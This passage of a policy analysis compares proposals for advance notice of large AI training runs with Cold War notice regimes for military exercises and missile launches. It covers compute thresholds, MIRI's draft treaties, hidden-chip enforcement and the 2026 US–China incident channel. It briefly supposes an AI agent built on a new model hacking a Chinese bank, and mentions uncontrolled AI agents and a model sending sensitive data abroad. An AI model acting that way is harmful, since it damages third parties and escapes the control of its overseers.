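| Who learns of the activity | All other states | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency |
| If nobody replies | The exercise goes ahead | The run may not start | The run may start after 30 days |
| Can others refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| The largest activities | Allowed with enough notice | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP, with rare exceptions | Same |

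Under the annotated draft, the agency would keep declared runs secret from other states unless it found a violation. A rival government would have to trust the agency and would learn less about lawful runs than the Stockholm states learned about one another's exercises.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would have an authority approve training in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) suggests a milder treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would let other countries stop a dangerous run without banning every run above a fixed size.

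### The cost to research

The November agreement also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways to spread training over scattered machines. Scher and colleagues admit that bans on research are normally a bad idea, and that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

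They reply that a limit on compute would not last without a limit on research. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 FLOP, which needs no report, to do what now takes 10^24. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with existing models may fall sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the four years to less than fourteen months. The limit on research would not cover particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models.

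This seems a sound answer for anyone who accepts the ceiling, but it makes the agreement much more demanding, because governments would have to monitor what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers work on. A duty to give notice would also become less effective as algorithms improved, but its members could lower the threshold without forbidding anyone's research.

### Enforcement

A cheat with more than 16 hidden chips would need much less than four years. The times below use the same assumptions as before. The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues, except for the 16-chip entry, which comes from MIRI's paper on thresholds.

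| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Can inspectors find the cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | With difficulty |
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Probably not reliably |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying, since a state that hid such a cluster could reach the ceiling in just over three weeks. The agreement's timetable also seems too optimistic. Governments have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but according to an appendix, the search for those with 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years.

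Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could keep control of declared facilities and newly made chips even if the thresholds fell. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and employ few people. They report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of some 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them. A reader of MIRI's post on the thresholds suggested that even 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could do that much computation in little more than a day, so no inspectorate could prevent such a run.

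Scher and colleagues rely on several overlapping safeguards, including sales records, foreign intelligence, whistleblower protections and short-notice inspections. If these revealed an attempt to build superintelligence, other states could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities. The threat of such measures might deter a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China using them against each other without risking a war.

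Compliance could also become less reassuring over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing capacity keeps growing while states obey a pause, so the later a state broke the agreement, the faster it would catch up with the most advanced existing models. The November agreement partly addresses this problem by letting the Executive Council cap the yearly production of AI chips.

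### When the limits would end

The November agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it:

- researchers have solved alignment problems (problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend) successfully for years;
- experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
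- a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to develop AI further.

Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds these conditions hard to apply. Governments might weigh the risks differently from any panel of experts, and if the global project needed a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out. None of the eight earlier treaties or treaty systems that Finke examined sets out conditions for ending it altogether. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

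Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be long enough. Nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is, so they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can shorten. Finke acknowledges that under fixed dates, developers could spend the five years preparing to race again.

A state could leave the November agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Few governments with an AI industry would regard that as a real right to leave. Finke would require only four months' notice, about as long as it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre so far.

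### Political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. MIRI replies that policies often lack support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes the more modest step of preserving governments' ability to impose such limits in case they later decide they need them.

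The agreement leaves existing models in use, so delay would make it harder to apply. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing research themselves. If later models can, governments would have to monitor what AI systems do as well as how developers train them, which would be more intrusive.

An appendix to the November agreement describes how governments might get there in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other in advance of major training runs above agreed thresholds. They would also exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most important AI systems, and on the location and capacity of their data centres. This comes close to the Stockholm pattern, although the appendix gives no thresholds or deadlines for the notices.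 Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The annotated draft advises against smaller first steps on the ground that the situation is already out of hand. That may be good advice if governments are ready to accept a ban, because spending years negotiating a system of notice could dangerously delay it. If they are not ready, a system of notice would not delay a ban, and it would give the two countries some practice in exchanging and checking information about training runs.

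## Notices proposed and promised in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither government has publicly offered to tell the other about a training run before it starts. American developers and their employees made or proposed safety commitments that year, but these concern planned runs only indirectly.

### The American proposal to China

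The US and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates the last round to May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume the talks.

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism". It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, describes a slightly higher bar, covering only incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication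 rather than anything like a treaty.

China did not immediately respond to the proposal. A Chinese negotiator called the talks "not bad", and the state news agency Xinhua reported that the two sides had discussed AI but did not mention the proposal. The Americans had kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, so the proposed exchange of information came without the concession China most wanted. Stanciuc notes that China has pressed to reopen those controls more consistently than it has pressed for anything else.

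It accepted within a week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published the day after Xi's visit ended, lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next meeting in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The term does not mean the superintelligence that MIRI's draft treaties are meant to prevent.

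Neither statement defines an incident. A week later, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and said he thought Beijing would agree, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The two governments seem to have agreed to have a channel before agreeing on what to send through it.

The November meetings added little on this point. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries had to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings even as they competed (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but gave no starting date for the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific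 summit in Shenzhen, the public still did not know how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

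### Notice after the event

Suppose the channel is working and an American developer starts a 90-day training run on 1 December 2026. The run ends on 28 February, and on 15 April an agent based on the new model hacks into a Chinese bank. The Chinese government would get its first official message that day at the earliest, 135 days after the run began, and only if the US government had heard of the hack and thought it serious enough to report. If nothing went wrong, no message would be due. A similar rule for armies would require a state to report a shell that landed across the border, but not the exercise in which its soldiers fired it.

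Rivals probably find it easier to discuss incidents than plans. According to Brown, Bessent said on *The Axios Show* that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and the use of AI by criminals or terrorists for cyber or biological attacks. Both governments would want early warning of such incidents, whereas a government that gave notice of a planned training run would mostly be showing its rival how far it had got.

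Bessent also thinks China has become more worried about its own models. He cited an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking. Brown notes a different worry in Beijing, that AI could weaken the Communist Party's control over information.

The channel may still be useful for advance notice later. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) argues that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis comes. Officials who already exchange messages about incidents could add messages about training runs without needing a new institution. The history of missile tests suggests that this could take a long time.

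### How rivals announce missile launches

A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack, just as a military exercise can look like the start of an invasion. Rival states have therefore had agreements since the 1970s to notify each other of some launches. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, finds that these agreements have often outlasted the friendlier relations that produced them.

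A 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each side to tell the other immediately about unexplained nuclear incidents, and to announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. France and Britain later signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union that left out the launch notices. The AI channel of 2026 likewise has a counterpart to the incident reports but not to the launch notices.

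The notice periods in the main agreements between rivals are all much shorter than Stockholm's 42 days:

| Agreement | What a state must announce | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1971 (nuclear accidents) | Missile launches beyond its territory towards the other state | In advance, with no fixed period |
| US–Soviet, 1972 (incidents at sea) | Any activity that endangers ships or aircraft on or over the high seas | 3 to 5 days |
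| US–Soviet, 1972 (missile defence) | Tests of anti-missile weapons | 10 days |
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | 24 hours |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Flight tests of ballistic missiles | 3 days |

A day's notice is enough for a missile launch because the notice only has to reach radar operators before the launch, and nobody has to arrange a visit. Under the 1988 agreement, the notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land, which reveals little about the missile itself. The 1972 rule on incidents at sea requires even less, since a warning to ships and aircraft does not have to identify the danger as a missile.

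The 1988 agreement has the best record. The United States and Russia still follow it, although in 2026 they have no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. But missile launches are unusually easy to monitor. Satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket within moments, so other states can quickly spot an unannounced launch or a false notice. The start of a training run gives no such signal, and a data centre may look much the same from above whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Good compliance with launch notices is therefore only weak evidence that states would be honest about training runs.

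### China's record on launch notices

China has accepted advance notice in some cases. In 2009 it signed an agreement with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in 2020 they extended it for ten years. China has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, through which 145 states have promised to announce such launches, and it has resisted a launch agreement with the United States. Alberque and colleagues report that China objects because of concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. Advance notice of a test would presumably give American ships and aircraft time to get into position and record it.

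In 2024, however, China notified several countries, including the United States, before firing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, though no agreement with Washington required it to. Alberque and colleagues think this may reflect a change in China's attitude and want the two presidents to build on it at their summits. This is probably the nearest precedent for China notifying Washington of a large training run, but it was a single voluntary notice of an event that American satellites would have seen anyway.

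The record of the United States and China is less encouraging. They set up a hotline in 1998 and, 28 years later, still have no agreement on announcing missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963 and took 25 years to reach such an agreement, in 1988. A channel for AI incidents could also exist for decades without leading to notice of training runs, and AI is developing much faster than missiles did.

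The United States and Russia also tried to go further than the 1988 agreement by planning a joint centre for exchanging launch data and a fuller system of notices before and after each launch. Both plans failed because of disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, and that broad and intrusive ones often fail.

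The Stockholm Document is a partial exception, since it was broad and fairly intrusive and states mostly obeyed it. But it took effect while relations between the two alliances were improving quickly. US-China relations in 2026 are harder to judge. The two leaders met three times that year, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the September summit. If the missile agreements are the better guide, the United States and China would do well to start with a notice that gives only a few facts about each training run.

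### The White House accord

The American government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements to learn about new models since the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports lapsed in 2025. According to Brown, Bessent said that the government's reviews of models were voluntary, but that the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns.

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to a first deadline of 31 December for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

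None of these three measures gives notice of a planned run, so there is no lead time to compare with Stockholm's. An auditor might find plans for a run in a company's records, but the announced deadlines include no duty to pass them to the government. China would learn nothing from the accord about what American companies were about to train, and none of the six companies is Chinese.

The auditors could still make a later system of notice more believable. Another government would have somewhat more reason to accept a developer's compute figure if an independent auditor had checked it against the developer's records. But that government would also have to trust the auditor, which the developer would be paying.

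The accord leaves a gap, because the administration can step in before a dangerous run only if it knows the run is coming. Companies may tell officials informally, and the largest ones probably have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House. Informal notice is much weaker than the quarterly reports the lapsed rule would have required.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

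Employees of AI companies have also pressed for stricter rules. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Advance notice could be one such tool, and methods for checking another country's runs would be others. But the employees asked only for work on tools in general, and did not promise to announce any run.

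Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

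The wait is longer than Stockholm's 42 days, but it begins after the training run is over. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, it could not use the model to help develop a successor until some time between 30 April and 30 May. Evaluators would have those two or three months to study the finished model. The wait would give early warning of the next generation only if the company needed the new model's help to build it. A company that could start the next run with its older models and human staff might not have to wait at all.

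The power to block training comes closer to advance notice. In the terms used earlier, it is approval, or at least a veto, and it would have to come with some duty to give notice, because a government cannot block a run it has not heard of. Amodei's outline does not appear to specify how many days ahead a company would have to report a run. The evaluators inside the laboratories would probably hear of one early, perhaps while the company was still reserving chips. Whatever they learned would go to American officials, and sharing any of it with Beijing would require a separate agreement.

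### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies use the regulation that covers them for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call in September, so the leaders of four of the five large American developers compared earlier were asking for a slowdown. A rich company can also pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one.

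The plan's terms address Sacks's objection fairly well, though not completely. Its duties would fall on companies at the frontier, not small developers. The wait would hurt most whichever company had just moved ahead, since only a company with a much stronger model would have to hold it back, and its rivals could use those months to catch up. However, a new company that reached the frontier would face the same burdens with less money.

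The objection is weaker against a plain duty to announce large runs. Even if the lapsed quarterly reports had taken ten times as many hours as the Commerce Department estimated, as the industry's complaints might suggest, they would have been a small expense for any company able to pay for a frontier training run.

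## Choosing a compute threshold

States that want to notify each other of large training runs must first agree on which runs count as large. The thresholds in existing laws and proposals differ by up to a factor of 10,000. MIRI's draft treaties require a report from 10^22 FLOP, the EU requires notice from 10^25, and the abandoned American rule started at 10^26. The two alliances in Stockholm began much closer together, at 6,000 and 20,000 troops. The Los Angeles Times reported that NATO's military advisers did not think the compromise would materially affect the agreement. A compute threshold needs more care because training runs grow much faster than armies did.

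### Two measures and a condition

Paragraph 31 of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) set a threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The forces also had to form a division or at least two brigades or regiments, and train in a single activity under a single command.

An AI version could count total FLOP instead of troops and cluster capacity instead of tanks. The wording below is the Stockholm rule adapted in this way, with the American figures filled in. No government has proposed it.

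> A state announces a training run that will use at least 10^26 FLOP, or occupy chips with a combined peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, provided that a fast network links the chips or one developer controls them all.

About 100,000 H100 chips provide 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the capacity measure only matters for shorter runs. If a developer spent ten days on such a cluster improving an existing model with reinforcement learning, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below the 10^26 threshold, but the capacity measure would still require notice.

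Capacity is also easier to check from outside. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images and building permits, but neither would show how long a particular run lasted.

The condition about networks and control determines which chips count together. A rule that mentioned only fast networks would miss a developer who trained one model at several distant sites over slower links, so chips controlled by one developer also count together. Under either condition, a cloud company's separate small jobs for hundreds of customers do not count as one notifiable run.

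Under the Stockholm rule, states did not have to give notice of tanks parked in a depot. The AI version likewise covers only chips being used for a training run, whereas the American draft covered anyone who had a large enough cluster. The American version would be easier to verify, since outsiders can hardly tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. But it is a declaration of forces, like the yearly data exchange that European states added in 1990, rather than advance notice of an activity.

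A capacity threshold could also favour one side. The data centre in Inner Mongolia described earlier has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, so a threshold of 100,000 would cover the largest American sites and leave this one out. American negotiators would probably object, as NATO did to limits that would have restricted mainly its own exercises. A threshold of about 32,000 H100s would cover all of these sites. It would also fit better with the measure of total training compute, because a cluster of that size takes 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

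### How many models each threshold would cover

The best public count is Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025. It contains 33 models from 12 developers: seven American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Another 22 models might belong on it. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI often inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

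Only forecasts are available for later dates. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the computing power available for AI and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on investment in the largest run and the number of notable models released each year. The first method gives a median of 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the second gives about 30.

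| Threshold | Where it appears | Models above it | Developers | Forecast for end of 2026 (Kumar and Manning, 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's threshold for reports | No reliable count | Unknown | None |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's ceiling | 50–100 by mid-2025 | Unknown | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 33 by mid-2025 | 12 | 77 (51–119) |
| 10^26 FLOP | American draft rule, California, New York | 2 by mid-2025 | 2 | 24 (12–38) |

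Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are the two models on the list above 10^26, though the figure for Claude is speculative. Grok 4 soon joined them.

Nobody has a good count of models above 10^22 FLOP because the databases mostly record notable models, such as those that cost a lot or have many users. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. A notice threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover more than 324 models, many of them from universities and small companies.

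The number of notices that would be manageable depends on what has to follow each one. Epoch AI's median projection is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030, an increase of at least 60 a year. A regulator that had to test each new model would need a large staff. But the Stockholm states exchanged notices of 48 exercises in 1987 without apparent difficulty, so 60 short notices a year would be manageable. Observers and inspectors, however, could attend only a few of the runs.

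### How fast runs outgrow the tiers

The Stockholm Document dealt with this by adding duties as exercises got larger. The four tiers started at 13,000, 17,000, 40,000 and 75,000 troops, so the highest was only 5.8 times the lowest. If the largest training runs grow by a factor of *g* each year, the time they take to pass through all four tiers is:

**years = ln(5.8) ÷ ln(*g*)**

At *g* = 4 this is about 15 months. In its latest measurement, from November 2026, Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which shortens the time to 13 months. Its 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, and at sixfold the time is less than a year.

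The table sets the lowest tier at 10^26 FLOP and keeps the Stockholm proportions. The last column compares each tier with Certain Challenge, a 1988 American exercise with 128,500 troops.

| Stockholm tier | Duty | AI equivalent | Largest run gets there after | Share of Certain Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 troops | Notice | 10^26 FLOP | Start | 10% |
| 17,000 | Observers | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 months | 13% |
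| 40,000 | Entry in the yearly calendar, or no exercise | 3.1 × 10^26 | 8 months | 31% |
| 75,000 | Two-year forecast, or no exercise | 5.8 × 10^26 | 13 months | 58% |

Actual growth in training compute comes in jumps. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and would have entered at the third tier.

The tiers are also too close together to tell apart reliably. The EU lets developers report compute with an error of up to 30%, which is about the gap between the notice and observer tiers. Outside estimates are less accurate. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, enough to confuse a run at the notice tier with one near the calendar tier. Inspectors under the Stockholm Document could count soldiers more accurately. An AI agreement should probably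 have fewer tiers, spaced further apart.

Growth in training compute may slow. Longer runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading developers have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once that share is large, the growth of their compute will depend more directly on total chip production, as Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training runs grew at that rate, they would pass through the four tiers in 23 months, which is still very fast for a diplomatic agreement.

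### Keeping the threshold current

European states lowered their fixed threshold for notifying military exercises more slowly than the exercises shrank, so it covered fewer of them over time. A fixed compute threshold would have the opposite problem and cover more training runs every year.

Frequent reviews would help. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and review the figure twice a year. The largest runs grow a little more than twofold in six months, so each correction would be small. The Commission could help developers plan by publishing the range it expected for the next few reviews. However, this advice is for a single regulator, and the United States and China would have to negotiate every change. If they managed it only every two years, the largest runs would grow 25-fold between changes.

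A threshold that rises by formula avoids repeated negotiation. The simplest formula multiplies the threshold by five every year. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run, and the largest runs grow only 2.5-fold a year. After three years, the threshold has risen 125-fold and the largest runs have grown about 16-fold. The threshold is then 80% of the largest run, so almost nobody would have to announce anything.

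Tying the threshold to the largest run would be safer. The Stockholm threshold of 13,000 troops was about a tenth of the size of the Certain Challenge exercise, and Kumar and Manning tested the same proportion for AI. They forecast that 14 to 16 models would come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far in each year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. They expect six to eight models a year within a factor of about three, which corresponds closely to the Stockholm tier of 40,000 troops.

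These numbers are steady partly because the method assumes that developers keep dividing compute among large and small models in much the same way. The historical record gives some independent support, since the actual numbers within a factor of ten were 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023, with no clear trend.

This formula works only if somebody knows the size of the largest run. In 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4's, probably because developers had stopped publishing figures. A system of notice could supply the missing number. Each year's threshold could then be a tenth of the largest run that any state announced the year before. But this would give states a reason to exaggerate. A state that doubled the figure for its largest run would double everyone's threshold, and could then avoid announcing some of its medium-sized runs. Erben and colleagues have a similar worry about companies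 that disclose information strategically. A limit on how much the threshold could rise in one year, say sixfold, would reduce the benefit of exaggerating.

States could also announce a fixed number of runs instead of setting a threshold. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were among the five largest by training compute when released. For advance notice, each state could announce its own five largest runs of the year, because no state knows its rivals' plans well enough to identify the worldwide top five. The number of notices would then stay the same however fast runs grew. Each government would only have to rank its own developers' runs, so it would matter less if all of them measured compute slightly inaccurately.

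The drawback is that the number five is arbitrary. A country with twenty enormous runs would announce only five of them, while a country with a small AI industry would announce five that were too small to interest other countries. Each government would also need to know about every large run on its territory to identify the five largest, and in 2025 the United States dropped its plan to collect that information.

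It may be best to combine a threshold at a tenth of the largest announced run with a duty on each state to announce its largest run of the year, even if that run falls below the threshold. European states considered a similar duty for military exercises in the 1990s, which would have prevented at least some of their blank calendars.

### Adding up the parts of a run

Developers could divide a large run into pieces below the threshold, as armies could with exercises. The answer is an aggregation rule, which might read:

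> All computation that changes a model's weights, or the weights of any model later merged into it, counts towards one total, even if it is split across stages, sites, companies or dates. A new notice is due each time the total is set to grow by the threshold amount.

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, three training stages of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each on the same model would together require notice, even if three companies ran them in different countries. The second sentence covers further training after the first notice, which the EU's rule apparently does not.

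A compute threshold is harder to apply to merged models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. They would count only the largest component because they think merging mostly pools existing abilities, but they admit that a developer could use merging to hide compute. Their choice makes sense for a law that attaches burdensome duties to the total. Under a system of notice, a developer whose compute is overcounted only has to send one extra message, so it seems better to add up all ten.

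The rule does not count the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose answers a smaller model learns from. It does not need to, as long as states must announce runs whether or not the developer intends to release the result, because the parent's training run would then have had its own notice.

Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and no run has an obvious start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice should then be due when a developer commits to training that it expects will pass the threshold within a set period. A period of one year would fit an annual calendar.

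### Whether compute is the right measure

All of this assumes that other governments learn something useful from the size of a run. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argues that compute does not determine what a model can do, that a model's abilities do not determine how risky it is, and that FLOP has limitations even as a unit of measurement.

The best evidence for the critics is algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI, estimates of the yearly reduction in compute needed for a given ability range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in 17 months to almost four years. Developers also differ in efficiency at any given time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly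 better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and capability. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, although these were plainly among the most advanced. Developers made them by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to an existing model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and its developer used about 20% of that for reinforcement learning, by an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, has a similar effect, because the small model can be much better than its own compute suggests.

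A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses when it answers questions. A reasoning model does better if it can work on a problem for longer, and a state with enough chips can run many copies at once. A country with a mediocre model and an enormous data centre might therefore worry its rivals more than a country with a better model and few chips to run it on.

Ball would therefore regulate the companies that build frontier models, including everything they train and how they manage safety. Under an agreement between rival states, each would have to open whole companies to the other instead of announcing single runs, which is far more than the Stockholm states accepted for their armies. A list of companies could also miss a military laboratory or a newcomer.

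Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of the criticism but reply that a threshold only selects which models deserve a closer look. Kumar and Manning, citing earlier work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, call it an initial filter. Belfield treats compute as a stand-in for abilities and risks, and expects the threshold to rise so that it affects only a few systems. MIRI, which wants much stricter rules, lists many of the same weaknesses as the critics but still uses compute, partly because outsiders can check it by monitoring chips.

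This reply works better for notice than for regulation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses compute as a possible sign, in a lawsuit, that a developer could have foreseen harm. A misleading figure could do real damage there, while a notice about a harmless model wastes only a few hours of an official's time. The Stockholm Document's threshold of 13,000 troops didn't measure danger either, and many exercises above it caused no concern.

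Advance notice also makes it easier to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold should show regulators what is coming next or cover every model with a given level of ability. To cover every such model, a regulator would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. Rival governments mainly want to know about models more capable than any that exist, and those have usually come from the largest runs, so their threshold should rise.

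The threshold would still miss some important models. MIRI describes DeepSeek-R1 as close to the frontier, but its training compute was less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. The Stockholm Document partly addressed this kind of problem by setting a lower threshold of 3,000 troops for landings and parachute assaults, because a small force of this type can be as alarming as a division on the ground. Some AI rules already make similar exceptions. The American order of 2023 set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, and MIRI's ceiling for further training of an old model is a tenth of its ceiling for a new one.

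A system of notice could adopt MIRI's proportion and require developers to announce reinforcement learning on a frontier model if the training would use at least a tenth of the ordinary compute threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, this lower threshold would have covered the ten-day run described earlier without the capacity measure. It would not have covered DeepSeek-R1, whose developer used far less compute and started from a smaller model.

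## Notices, annual calendars and two-year forecasts for training runs

The Stockholm Document set three deadlines for announcing military exercises. States had to give full notice 42 days ahead, list exercises in a yearly calendar by 15 November of the year before, and forecast the largest ones by 15 November of the year before that. For training runs, the 42-day notice would work fairly well, the calendar would need updates during the year, and the two-year forecast would make more sense for data centres than for runs. No government has proposed such a timetable for training runs, and the rules suggested below adapt the Stockholm ones.

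### How long runs last and how often plans change

Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. It expects this growth to end when runs last around 8.6 months, most likely in 2027. This is because a developer that starts early has to train with older chips and methods, so it gets less out of each hour than a competitor that starts later and finishes on the same day.

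Epoch AI estimates that computing becomes 1.35 times cheaper each year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. A run that starts a year later therefore gets about four times as much from the same money and time. For a fixed finishing date, the best length works out as:

**length in years = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.715, or 8.6 months**

The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 6 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a full year as the limit and forecasts that runs will reach it around 2029.

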